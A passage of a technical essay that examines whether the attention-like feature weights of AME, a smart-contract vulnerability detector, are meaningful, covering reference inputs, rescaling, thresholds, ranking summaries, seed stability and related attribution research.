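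Better attribution methods make the choice of reference input explicit, but the weights still depend on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where both are 1. The example fits reentrancy well if $x_1$ is 1 when a function sends money with `call.value` and $x_2$ is 1 when it fails to reduce the balance first. The model then flags only functions with both properties. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each feature's effect on the way. If the reference is (0, 0), a function with neither property, each feature gets 0.5. If the reference is (1, 0), a function that sends money but reduces the balance in time, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1.

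Both are correct answers to different questions. A developer who has to keep the payment needs the second, because it compares the faulty function with a repaired version that still pays users. AME's weights have no such reference, so it is unclear what comparison the 0.26 for `callValueInvocation` is based on.

### Changing the weights without changing a prediction

AME's weights also depend on the scale of the vectors inside the network, which can change without affecting the predictions. The earlier toy network has gates of 0.8 and 0.5 and read-out weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If we double the second feature's vector from (0, 1) to (0, 2) and halve its gate to 0.25, the gated vector is still (0, 0.5), so *v* and the label stay the same for any final layer. But the second feature's inner product with *v* doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, so the weights become 0.45 and 0.55 and the second feature now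 ranks first.

Applying this to AME is an original argument, not a published finding, but the property behind it is well known. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes it for networks that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If someone divides all the parameters of one layer by a positive constant and multiplies the next layer's parameters, except its biases (the fixed numbers it adds), by the same constant, every output of the network stays the same.

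In AME, $h_2$ is the vector that the encoder for `enoughBalance` produces. Choose any positive constant *c* and change the network as follows:

1. Multiply the parameters of the encoder's last layer by *c*. Its output becomes $c\,h_2$ for every function.
2. In the next layer, divide the parameters that multiply this output by *c*. The two changes cancel, so *v* stays the same, and so does every label.
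3. Compute the read-out weights as before. The score for `enoughBalance` is now $\langle c\,h_2, v\rangle = c\,\langle h_2, v\rangle$, which is *c* times the old score, while the other three scores are unchanged.

The published weights do not reveal the scores themselves, only the differences between them. Scores of 1.000, 0.840, 0.962 and 0.882 would produce exactly these weights. Doubling the second score has this effect:

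| Feature | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph feature | 1.000 | 0.27 | 1.000 | 0.21 |
| `enoughBalance` | 0.840 | 0.23 | 1.680 | 0.41 |
| `callValueInvocation` | 0.962 | 0.26 | 0.962 | 0.20 |
| `balanceDeduction` | 0.882 | 0.24 | 0.882 | 0.18 |

`enoughBalance` moves from last place to first, with almost twice the weight of any other feature. For any function, both versions of the network give the same label. Other values of *c* could give `enoughBalance` any weight between 0.11 and 1.

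The size of the effect depends on the assumed scores. If they were 10.000, 9.840, 9.962 and 9.882, the published weights would be the same, but doubling the second score would give `enoughBalance` nearly all the weight. If its score were 0, doubling it would leave the weights unchanged.

Scaling all four encoders by the same constant needs no such assumption, because it multiplies every difference between scores by that constant. With a constant of 10, the weights for `withdraw` become 0.46, 0.09, 0.31 and 0.14, in the same order as in the table, and the graph feature looks about five times as important as the balance check. With a constant of 0.1, all four weights round to 0.25. So even the published weights may be nearly equal only because of the encoders' scale.

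The argument requires the encoder's last layer to be linear or end in a ReLU, because only then does multiplying its parameters by *c* multiply its output by *c*. A function such as tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, would break the exact equivalence. AME's encoders consist of three fully connected layers, but Liu and colleagues do not state which function, if any, follows the last one.

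There must also be a layer between the encoders and *v* to offset the change. AME probably has one, because an inner product needs two vectors of equal length, and four concatenated vectors are longer than any one of them. If AME instead compared each encoder's output with its own section of *v*, the layer after *v* could offset the change. Doubling $h_2$ would then also double its section of *v* and quadruple the score, and `enoughBalance` would reach 0.79.

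Training could just as well have produced one of these rescaled copies instead of AME. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes this point about networks in general, noting that when two sets of parameters give the same function, training may end at either of them, depending for instance on the random starting values. The paper therefore requires attributions to be identical for any two networks that compute the same function, a condition it calls implementation invariance. AME's weights violate implementation invariance if the conditions above hold. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) raises the same objection to a method that looks for interactions between features in a network's first layer, because that layer can differ greatly between two networks with identical outputs.

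Training may make some scales more likely than others. Liu and colleagues trained CGE with an L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the parameters to the error that training reduces. If AME had the same penalty, training would tend towards the version in which the layers before and after $h_2$ have parameters of similar total size. The scale would no longer be arbitrary, but it would reflect what keeps the penalty small, which has little to do with why `withdraw` is vulnerable.

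Attention weights inside language models have a similar problem, which researchers have partly solved. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, an early language model in which each attention weight multiplies a vector. BERT gave very large weights to a marker that separates two passages of text, but the marker contributed little because the vectors those weights multiplied were short, and tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the length of each vector after multiplying it by its weight. In a system that translated German into English, this measure matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone.

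That remedy requires the network to multiply the weight and the vector, which AME does not do. A simpler repair would be to divide each encoder's output by its length before taking the inner product, so that only its direction counts. This would remove the effect of *c*, but single entries of a vector can be rescaled in the same way. If $h_i$ is (1, 1) and *v* is (1, 0), the cosine of the angle between them, which measures how similar their directions are, is 0.71. Tripling the first entry of $h_i$ and undoing the change in the next layer raises the cosine to 0.95, again without changing any prediction.

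### What a weight does measure

After training, the parameters and the scale are fixed, so within one model a weight still measures how well a feature's encoding aligns with *v* compared with the other encodings. For `withdraw`, the graph feature's encoding had the largest inner product with *v* and the encoding of `enoughBalance` had the smallest.

This allows some comparisons between functions. If the ratio of the `enoughBalance` weight to the `callValueInvocation` weight is 0.88 in `withdraw` and 1.5 in another function, AME represented the two functions differently, and a researcher could look for the cause in the code. Comparing weights between separately trained models would be unsafe. If Liu and colleagues retrained AME on newer contracts and the `enoughBalance` weight for `withdraw` rose from 0.23 to 0.41, the new model might rely more on balance checks, or its encoder might produce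 longer vectors.

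## When does a weight count as high?

Liu and colleagues call a weight high if it is greater than a "preset" threshold, σ = 0.25, and give no reason for this value. The four weights in AME sum to 1, so their average is always 0.25, and a "high" weight is one that is above average for its function.

Because the four weights sum to 1, they cannot all be above 0.25, and at least one must be unless all four are equal. Apart from that case, every function has one, two or three high features, including safe functions and functions with none of the expert patterns. A reader therefore learns nothing about a function from the mere presence of a high feature.

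How many features pass depends on how the scores are spread. A feature's weight exceeds 1/n when its score satisfies

$$s_i > \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average in which larger scores have more influence. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give three high weights of 0.30 each, because the fourth score is lower. Scores of 3, 1.5, 0 and 0 give only one high weight. The second feature's score is above the ordinary average of 1.125, but its weight is only 0.17 because the first feature has three quarters of the total weight.

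In some detectors, high weights go with safe code, so a high weight isn't always a warning sign. Al Atiiq and colleagues ranked the attention heads of their language model, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. The top five all responded more strongly to safe code. The top-ranked head had sharp peaks on particular words and symbols in safe functions, while its attention to vulnerable functions was weak and spread out.

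### Moving the threshold

Liu and colleagues don't name a separate threshold for the warnings they propose about highly weighted patterns in flagged functions, so 0.25 is the obvious candidate. The weights for `withdraw` are nearly equal, so small changes to the threshold change the warning completely:

| Threshold | Features that pass | Patterns in the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 4 | `callValueInvocation`, `balanceDeduction`, `enoughBalance` |
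| 0.235 | 3 | `callValueInvocation`, `balanceDeduction` |
| 0.25 | 2 | `callValueInvocation` |
| 0.265 | 1 (the graph feature) | none |
| 0.28 | 0 | none |

With a threshold of 0.25, the user learns only that the function contains `call.value`, which a text search would also show. The pattern that describes the actual mistake, `balanceDeduction`, has a weight of 0.24 and is excluded. A threshold of 0.235 would include it, but nothing in the weights makes 0.235 a better choice than 0.25.

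The warning also depends on the network's internal scale. Under the conditions described earlier, multiplying the output of all four encoders by 30 would leave every label unchanged. But it would raise the graph feature's weight to about 0.74 and lower the `callValueInvocation` weight to 0.24, which would leave the warning empty.

How strict a fixed threshold is also depends on the number of features. *UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a C function of 11 lines that the detector LineVul correctly flagged. LineVul gives each line a weight based on attention, and these weights sum to 1. Only one line, with a weight of 0.27, exceeds a threshold of 0.25. If the threshold is instead the uniform weight, 1/11 or about 0.09, four lines exceed it. The flawed line, which opens a file without checking whether its name leads somewhere else, has a weight of 0.08, below both thresholds.

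One remedy is to express each weight as a multiple of the uniform weight. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this for attention weights in several language models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. The plotted distribution of these multiples has a bend between 1.5 and 2.5, which separates the many nearly uniform weights from a few unusually large ones. For four features, that range would correspond to weights of 0.375 to 0.625. The largest weight for `withdraw` is only 1.08 times the uniform weight.

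The range itself may not apply to AME, whose weights have a different function and cannot exceed four times the uniform weight. But Liu and colleagues could have made the same plot from their test set. A bend in the plot would have given them a reason to choose a particular threshold, and the absence of a bend would have suggested that AME's weights don't fall into "high" and "low" groups.

### Merging and splitting features

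The result also depends on what counts as one feature. The three patterns for `withdraw` have a combined weight of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the graph feature. If the threshold is always the uniform weight, three ways of grouping the same numbers give three different answers:

| Grouping | Weights | Uniform weight | High features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate features | graph 0.27, transfer 0.26, deduction 0.24, check 0.23 | 0.25 | graph, transfer |
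| Balance patterns merged | graph 0.27, transfer 0.26, balance 0.47 | 0.33 | balance |
| All patterns merged | graph 0.27, patterns 0.73 | 0.50 | patterns |

The 0.73 comes only from arithmetic on the published weights. A model trained with a single merged pattern feature would compute a new inner product for that feature, so its weight might not be 0.73. For example, if the merged feature's score were the average of the three pattern scores, its weight would be 0.47 and the graph feature's would be higher, at 0.53.

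*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem with images. A larger region naturally receives a larger share of the attribution, and the whole image always receives 100%, so the paper compares each region's share of the attribution with its share of the image. The same comparison can be made for AME. The three patterns make up 75% of its features and have 73% of the weight, while the graph makes up 25% and has 27%. Both shares of the weight are close to what equal weighting would give.

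More careful attribution methods can also be sensitive to how developers represent features. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect over the orders in which the features could be added. When they grouped people's ages into 12 ranges without changing the model, which predicts income, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth for one person. In other tests, merging two racial categories reduced the importance of race to nearly 0.

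The effect is not always this large. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared the effect of grouping values into ranges with the random variation of the explanation tools, and found that grouping barely changed the rankings. For LIME, a tool that explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model around it, running the tool again changed the ranking more than grouping did. An equivalent check for AME would train it several times and measure how much the weights for `withdraw` vary. If they vary by 0.02 between runs, the difference between 0.24 and 0.26 means little. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

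### Taking the top k

A detector could report the *k* features with the highest weights instead of using a threshold. For `withdraw`, *k* = 2 gives the same result as σ = 0.25. The top *k* would not change if all encoders were scaled by the same constant, but the method assumes that every function has the same number of relevant features. Zhou and colleagues note that a small *k* can miss important features, while a large one can add unnecessary ones that obscure the model's reasoning.

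A fixed *k* can fit real code poorly because the number of flawed statements varies between functions. For *SBVUL* (2026), researchers marked 380 exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions. Of these functions, 118 had one such statement, 46 had two, and the other 36 had almost five on average. Even a perfect ranking with *k* = 1 would find only 200 of the 380 statements. With *k* = 2, it would find 282 but also report 118 harmless ones.

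*Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses top-*k* selection to train a detector called WAVES without labels for individual statements. WAVES ranks the statements of a function by their predicted scores and gives the top *k* the function's label as a training target. If *k* is 3 and a vulnerable function has one flawed statement, WAVES labels at least two harmless statements as vulnerable. A badly chosen *k* therefore affects what WAVES learns as well as what it shows the user.

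Scores can also be evaluated without a cut. In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) rescale the scores of a function's lines to between 0 and 1. They treat each line's score as how far that line belongs to the set of highlighted lines, and measure the overlap with the lines known to be flawed. If three lines score 1, 0.5 and 0 and only the second is flawed, the overlap is 0.5 out of a possible 2, or 0.25. This works for comparing detectors, but a developer who wants a short list of lines to inspect still needs a cut.

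### Calibrating the cut

Three other methods use data to set the threshold for a high weight. No detector published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply any of them to its feature weights, although some use related methods for their verdicts.

**Irrelevant features.** Kursa and Rudnicki's *Boruta* (2026), a software package for choosing features, compares real features with deliberately useless ones. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes the procedure:

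1. Copy each feature and shuffle the copy's values among the examples. This "shadow" has the same values overall but no longer carries information about the label.
2. Train a model on the real features and the shadows together, and compute the importance of each.
3. Give a real feature a hit if it is more important than the best shadow.
4. Repeat with new shadows. Keep the features that score a hit in significantly more than half of the rounds, and reject those that do so in significantly fewer.

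A feature with 16 hits in 20 rounds would be a good candidate to keep, because a fair coin comes up heads at least 16 times in 20 tosses only 0.6% of the time.

With four shadows added, AME would have eight features and a uniform weight of 0.125, and the highest shadow weight would replace σ. The graph feature is a vector, so its entries would have to be shuffled together. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) shuffles blocks of variables this way. But if every function in the reentrancy data contains `call.value`, shuffling that pattern changes nothing, so its shadow is an exact copy.

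Boruta also needs an importance measure that gives useless features low values. AME's read-out weights may not do this, since a feature that doesn't affect the prediction can still get a high weight, and so could a shadow feature.

**Shuffled labels.** Another method shuffles the labels instead of the features. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes a version that retrains the model several times on shuffled labels and keeps the features whose original importance exceeds their importance in every shuffled run. A faster alternative is to fit a normal distribution to the results of fewer runs. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data* uses a related method to detect hepatitis C from blood samples. Its importances sum to 1, as AME's weights do.

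For AME, this would give each feature its own threshold. Suppose that after training on shuffled labels, `callValueInvocation` had an average weight of 0.25 for `withdraw`. The published 0.26 would be within the normal range if that weight typically varied by 0.02 between runs, but far outside it if the weight varied by only 0.002.

Shuffling the labels also preserves the overlap between the graph and the patterns, which Boruta's shadow features would break. But the method assumes that a network trained on meaningless labels is a fair comparison. That network's encoders could produce outputs on a different scale, which would change the weights for reasons unrelated to relevance.

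In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) trained a detector to flag vulnerable functions and name the type of weakness. Versions trained with the true types and with shuffled types were statistically indistinguishable at flagging functions, so there was no evidence that the meaning of the types had helped.

**A stated error rate.** The third method starts from how often the user is willing to accept a misleading warning. It requires a set of *n* functions for which someone has determined which patterns are relevant. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to summaries of medical documents, gives a general rule. Applied to AME, it would choose the lowest threshold for which

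$$\frac{(\text{functions with a misleading warning}) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 functions and α = 0.10, at most 9 could have a misleading warning. The expected rate for a new function would then be no more than 10%.

A threshold high enough to prevent all warnings also satisfies this guarantee, so meeting it doesn't ensure that the warnings are useful. Limiting the share of warnings that are wrong would be more useful, but that share can rise when a higher threshold removes a correct warning, and the simple rule doesn't cover such cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to these cases and applies the method to highlighted tumour regions in medical images.

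The meaning of "misleading" depends on how the relevant patterns are identified. If experts identify them, the threshold controls how often the warnings are implausible. Controlling how often the warnings are unfaithful would require testing which patterns the detector's output depends on.

Researchers already calibrate the outputs of vulnerability detectors. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) studies confidence thresholds for accepting or deferring predictions, and *ObliVul* (2026) adjusts its risk scores using a separate set of functions.

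The guarantee from the rule in *CARE* holds only if new functions resemble those used to set the threshold, and in software they often don't. Le and Huynh chose a threshold for their detector's probabilities on one set of functions and applied it to later code. The detector still ranked a vulnerable function above a safe one 78% of the time, but no vulnerable function reached the threshold. A threshold for AME's weights that worked on contracts from 2021 could fail on newer ones in the same way, even if the ranking of the features stayed informative.

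## What does ranking features by how often they score highly measure?

Liu and colleagues rank the four features by summarising each feature's weights over all the functions they tested. They count how often a feature's weight exceeds 0.25 and how often it is the largest of the four, and they compute the weight's mean and standard deviation. They conclude that the graph feature has a "leading role in the label prediction".

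The graph feature usually has a high weight. It also has the largest weight more often than any other feature for all three flaws, and it has the highest mean. For reentrancy, `callValueInvocation` and `balanceDeduction` rank second and third by the share of their weights above the threshold, and `enoughBalance` ranks last. The four weights for `withdraw` have the same order. For timestamp dependence, `timestampAssign` and `timestampContamination` often have high weights.

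### Three summaries, three possible rankings

The summaries don't have to agree. Suppose a detector has four features, A to D, and only two sets of weights ever occur, one in 60% of functions and the other in 40%:

| Feature | Weight in 60% of functions | Weight in 40% of functions | Share above 0.25 | Share with the largest weight | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.26 | 100% | 0% | 0.260 | 0 |
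| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.17 | 60% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.17 | 60% | 0% | 0.242 | 0.059 |

A ranks first by share above threshold and by mean, but it never has the largest weight. B ranks last by share above threshold and second by mean. Counting how often a weight passes 0.25 treats 0.26 and 0.40 alike, so A passes narrowly every time and each pass counts as much as B's 0.40.

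The ranking by threshold also depends on σ. If σ rises from 0.25 to 0.28, A's share falls from 100% to 0% while the other three shares stay the same, so A drops from first place to last. If σ rises to 0.35, only B ever passes, so B ranks first.

The rankings don't show how much a feature's weight varies between functions, which the standard deviation measures. A's weight is the same in every function, so it can't help explain why the detector treated two functions differently. B's weight varies the most, so it would help the most with that question.

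The network's internal scale also affects the summaries differently. Multiplying every encoder's output by the same constant does not change the order of the weights in each function, so it does not change how often a feature has the largest weight, but it can change the share above threshold. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 1.5, 0 and 0, the second feature had a weight of 0.17. Dividing all the scores by ten raises its weight to 0.26, which is above the threshold. Rescaling a single encoder can change all three summaries.

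In AME, all three summaries put the graph feature first, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of summary. But they all use the same read-out weights, and a graph encoder that produced longer vectors could raise the graph feature in all three. Liu and colleagues also tested AME without the graph feature, which is better evidence of its importance.

### A pattern that probably never varied

As noted earlier, AME's reentrancy test probably contained only functions with a `call.value` command. If so, `callValueInvocation` could not have helped to separate vulnerable functions from safe ones, even though its second place looks sensible because reentrancy in these data requires that command.

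Liu and colleagues state this restriction only for CGE, so extending it to AME is an inference. But both papers compare their detector with the same eleven methods, and all 44 reentrancy figures for these methods (accuracy, recall, precision and F1 score) are identical, not just Slither's accuracy. At the least, Liu and colleagues used the same results for both comparisons.

AME's own results also point to a restricted test set. They make it possible to work out what share of the tested functions were vulnerable:

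1. AME's recall was 89.69%, so for every 100 vulnerable functions it found 89.69 and missed 10.31.
2. Its precision was 86.25%, so those 89.69 correct alarms came with 14.30 false ones.
3. That makes 24.61 errors. AME's accuracy was 90.19%, so errors were 9.81% of all tested functions, and the total was about 251.
4. The vulnerable share was therefore 100 out of 251, or about 40%.

A random sample of the Ethereum functions could not have contained so many, because only 1.6% of them contain `call.value` and the rest are safe from this attack. On a random sample, a program that labeled every function safe would have been right more than 98% of the time and easily beaten AME.

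If the weight summaries come from the same restricted set, they rank a pattern that never varied within it. Such a feature can even rank first, as a small invented network shows. Its first feature is (1, 0) for every function. Its second is (0, 0.8) for vulnerable functions and (0, −0.8) for safe ones. The network adds the two to get *v* and labels a function as vulnerable if the second entry of *v* is positive. Every label is correct, and removing the first feature would change none of them. For both vulnerable and safe functions, the inner products with *v* are 1 for the first feature and 0.64 for the second. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.59 and 0.41. The useless feature has the larger weight in every function and the higher mean weight. It is also the only one whose weight ever exceeds 0.5, the uniform weight for two features, as 0.25 is for AME's four.

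Liu and colleagues may instead have computed the weight summaries on a random fifth of all the Ethereum functions, about 61,000, even though the accuracy figures come from a smaller set. The `callValueInvocation` pattern would then have been absent from about 98% of them, and its rank would mostly reflect the weight of an absent pattern. Either way, its second-place rank is not evidence that AME uses the presence of `call.value` to separate vulnerable from safe functions.

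The same calculation for timestamp dependence gives a vulnerable share of about 41%, although only 1.6% of the functions contain `block.timestamp`. The pattern `timestampInvocation` was therefore probably constant or nearly constant in that test. Yet Liu and colleagues don't list it among the patterns that often have high weights. One apparently constant pattern ranks second and the other seems to rank low, so we can't tell from this kind of rank whether a pattern varied.

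### Safe and vulnerable functions in one pool

Liu and colleagues count how often each feature scores highly across all tested functions. If the calculation above is right, about 60% of those functions were safe. A feature can therefore rank highly because of its weights in safe functions, but a developer who receives a warning wants to know which features matter in flagged ones.

Suppose AME flags 400 of 1,000 functions, and two patterns have high weights this often:

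| Pattern | High in 400 flagged functions | High in 600 functions labelled safe | High in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `balanceDeduction` | 320 (80%) | 120 (20%) | 440 (44%) |
| `enoughBalance` | 120 (30%) | 420 (70%) | 540 (54%) |

The pooled ranking puts `enoughBalance` first, but among flagged functions, `balanceDeduction` has a high weight far more often. Both rankings are correct for the functions they cover, but only the second would help someone deciding which pattern to check after a warning.

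Separating functions by label still leaves AME's mistakes in the count. Its precision for reentrancy was 86.25%, so about 14% of the functions it flagged were safe. A pattern that often had a high weight in these false alarms would rise in the ranking for flagged functions, even though a developer might want to treat it with suspicion. Counting high weights separately for correct alarms, false alarms, missed flaws and correctly cleared functions would reveal such patterns, using only the labels and weights that AME already produced.

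### Frequent features and common features

Researchers have used similar counts to interpret other detectors. Jindal, Salls and colleagues (2019), in *Neurlux*, presented a network that detects malware by reading a report of what a program did in an isolated environment. Neurlux uses attention weights on the words of the report. For 100 malicious programs, Jindal and colleagues took the ten words with the most attention and counted what kind of behaviour each word described. They also trained separate models on one kind of behaviour at a time:

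| Behaviour | Count among the most attended words | Accuracy of a model trained on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| File operations | 831 | 97.8% |
| Calls to the operating system | 305 | 86.5% |
| Network activity | 107 | not given |
| Loading of shared libraries | 95 | 96.0% |
| Mutexes (locks on shared resources) | 72 | 80.8% |
| Changes to the Windows registry | 20 | 94.4% |

Jindal and colleagues point out that file operations come first in both columns, but the rest of the rankings largely disagree. Registry changes had the lowest count, yet a model trained on them alone reached an accuracy of 94.4%, well above that for operating-system calls, which had the second-highest count. The count is therefore a poor guide to which behaviours are informative. This doesn't prove that the attention count is wrong, because the accuracy shows how much information registry changes contain, and Neurlux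 may not have needed that information.

The counts are also hard to interpret. Ten words from each of 100 programs make 1,000, but the counts add up to 1,430. Some words may have counted towards several behaviours, though Jindal and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't report how many words of each kind the reports contained. File operations account for 58% of the total count, but picking words at random would give about the same share if 58% of all the words described file operations.

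In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) used explanation tools to score the lines of C functions for seven detectors, and took the ten highest-scoring lines of each function. To correct for how common keywords are overall, they compared how often eight keywords appeared in these lines with how often they appeared in whole functions.

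Of the eight keywords, `if` was the most frequent in the top lines for every detector. In LineVul's top lines, it appeared 11.5 times per 100 lines, compared with 3.5 times for `error`. But `if` is also common in whole functions, where it appears 10.8 times per 100 lines, compared with once for `error`. Averaged over the seven detectors, `error` was 2.79 times as frequent in the top lines as in whole functions, the highest ratio of the eight keywords. The ratio for `if` was 1.10, the lowest.

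Even a feature with a high ratio may not be a good reason for a verdict. Printing error messages was the feature that stood out most across the detectors, but the lines ranked second and third in one safe function that LineVul wrongly flagged both did this.

*Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Ni, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does not correct for how common each type of statement is. It counts how often 15 types appear in the ten highest-scoring lines, for five detectors. Function calls and field expressions, which access one part of a larger data structure, made up more than half of the total. Ni and colleagues infer that the detectors treat these operations as the riskiest, but both are very common in C code and might make up half of any ten lines. Loops and `switch` statements had low counts, which Ni and colleagues attribute to their being simple and less prone to flaws,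 though they may just be rarer.

By contrast, Ni and colleagues counted only vulnerable functions that the detector had classified correctly. This avoids the pooling problem, but their count cannot show which features scored highly when the detectors were wrong.

AME needs a different correction, because each of its four features occurs exactly once per function. A natural one is to take the share of flagged functions in which a feature's weight is above the threshold and divide it by the same share for all functions. In the invented example above, this gives 80/44, or 1.8, for `balanceDeduction` and 30/54, or 0.6, for `enoughBalance`. A feature whose weight is high equally often in both groups would have a ratio of 1, however high its rank.

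Chance also affects comparisons between detectors. Steenhoek and colleagues found that LineVul and another detector, ReGVD, shared 6.88 of their ten top lines on average, while PLBART and Devign shared only 3.38. In a function of 30 lines, two random selections of ten lines would share 3.33 on average, so an overlap of 3.38 could mean almost no agreement beyond chance. In a function of 100 lines, random selections would share only 1 on average, so the same overlap would mean considerable agreement. An average over functions of different lengths mixes these cases.

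### Would other functions give the same ranking?

A feature ranking may change when it is computed on a different set of functions, even if the detector stays the same. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) shows the same effect in a model trained on bike-sharing data. It ranks the model's features on 1,000 separate samples of 50 observations each. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%.

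They propose reporting a range of possible ranks for each feature. For AME's mean weights, the method would work as follows:

1. For each pair of features, take the difference between their weights in every tested function.
2. Test whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero. Comparing the weights within each function matters, because they sum to 1 and so depend on one another.
3. Make the tests stricter to allow for the number of pairs, since more tests mean more chances of a false result.
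4. A feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features clearly above it. Its worst possible rank is 4 minus the number clearly below it.

If the graph feature were clearly above all three patterns, but the patterns were too close to separate, the graph feature would have rank 1 and each pattern would have a rank range of 2 to 4. The data would not support listing the patterns as second, third and fourth.

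A similar check works for the share above threshold. Suppose `callValueInvocation` has a high weight in 520 of 1,000 functions and `balanceDeduction` in 490. The difference comes entirely from functions where only one of the two has a high weight. Suppose there are 250 such functions for the first feature and 220 for the second, a gap of 30. Deciding each of these 470 functions by a coin toss would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time, so the order of second and third place would be uncertain.

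*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) instead presents a procedure that works down from the top of the ranking. It tests whether the first feature is really above all the others, then whether the second is above all those below it, and stops at the first failure. The result is the number of top places that the data support, which can be zero. The procedure also covers tools such as SHAP and LIME, whose scores can change between runs because they rely on random sampling. A trained AME doesn't have this problem because it always computes the same weights for the same function.

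With enough functions, these tests detect gaps too small to matter. If the difference between two features' weights has a standard deviation of 0.03 across 1,000 functions, an average gap of 0.002 is statistically significant. This would establish only which feature has the higher mean weight in that trained network.

### Would another training run give the same ranking?

Training begins with random parameters and processes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed controls this randomness, and changing it can change a detector considerably. Steenhoek and colleagues trained nine vulnerability detectors with three seeds each, on the same data. On average, 34.9% of the test functions did not get the same label in all three runs, yet the average standard deviation of the F1 score was only 2.9 percentage points. Two versions of a detector can therefore have similar F1 scores but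 flag different functions, so a ranking based on flagged code can draw on a different set of functions for each seed.

Attention weights can change in the same way. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers with identical settings but different random seeds. On average, 40–60% of the most important words or other input units differed between runs. In one example, two networks correctly classified the same text with high confidence but assigned attention to completely different words.

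*Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* reports a similar result for overall feature importance. In this 2022 paper, a network trained five times on each of two datasets produced importance scores that did not correlate between runs.

Other rankings are very stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across seeds using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On elite football data, the average correlation was 0.990 for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and 0.909 for a neural network. How stable a ranking is under retraining thus depends on the model, the data and the importance measure, so researchers would have to measure it for AME.

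There is a reason to expect trouble in AME's case, because its features overlap. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, which here means that it follows the importance scores of the model it describes.
- It is stable, so retraining does not change it.
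- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order.

To prove this, suppose two training runs produce equally good models, but feature A has the higher importance score in one and feature B in the other. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves A and B unordered, which makes it incomplete. Correlated features make such pairs of models likely, because a model can learn to rely on either feature for the same information. If the two features are interchangeable, either order is equally likely. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

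Their remedy is to train many models, average the importance scores, and report a tie where the average shows no clear difference. The number of models required is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true average gap between two features and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of that gap between training runs. If the mean weights of `callValueInvocation` and `balanceDeduction` differed by 0.01 on average, and the gap typically varied by 0.03 from run to run, Liu and colleagues would need 25 trained copies of AME. A gap of 0.02 would require only 7.

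The scale of AME's encoders can differ between runs, and a run with a large scale produces more extreme weights, which have more influence on the mean across runs. Ranking the features within each run and averaging the ranks would avoid this, although a change in the scale of a single encoder could still alter the ranks.

Averaging also cannot correct an error that occurs in every run. If all 25 training runs of the small network with the constant feature ended with similar vectors, that feature would rank first every time, and the ranking would be stable but wrong.

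## Do attention-like weights track what a prediction depends on?

Many developers of vulnerability detectors assume that attention-like weights track what a prediction depends on. Liu and colleagues computed AME's weights because they believed that attention highlights important features. In a survey of the field, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Analysis in Smart Contracts*, Ozdag (2025) likewise treats the attention weight of a piece of code as its importance for the prediction, and considers it an advantage that auditors can inspect these weights.

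Researchers who tested attention weights, mostly on text, found that the weights often follow the prediction only loosely. A closer link seemed likely because, in most attention networks, each weight multiplies a vector, so an item with a larger weight has a larger share in the mixture that the network classifies. AME's weights don't multiply anything, so some of these tests can't be used on AME, though others still can.

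### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify texts, answer questions about a passage, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these networks contained a BiLSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word. Attention multiplies each vector by a weight and adds up the results, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction.

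Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures: the gradient (the output's sensitivity to a small change in the word) and the leave-one-out score (the change in the output after deleting the word). To compare two rankings of the words, they used Kendall's τ:

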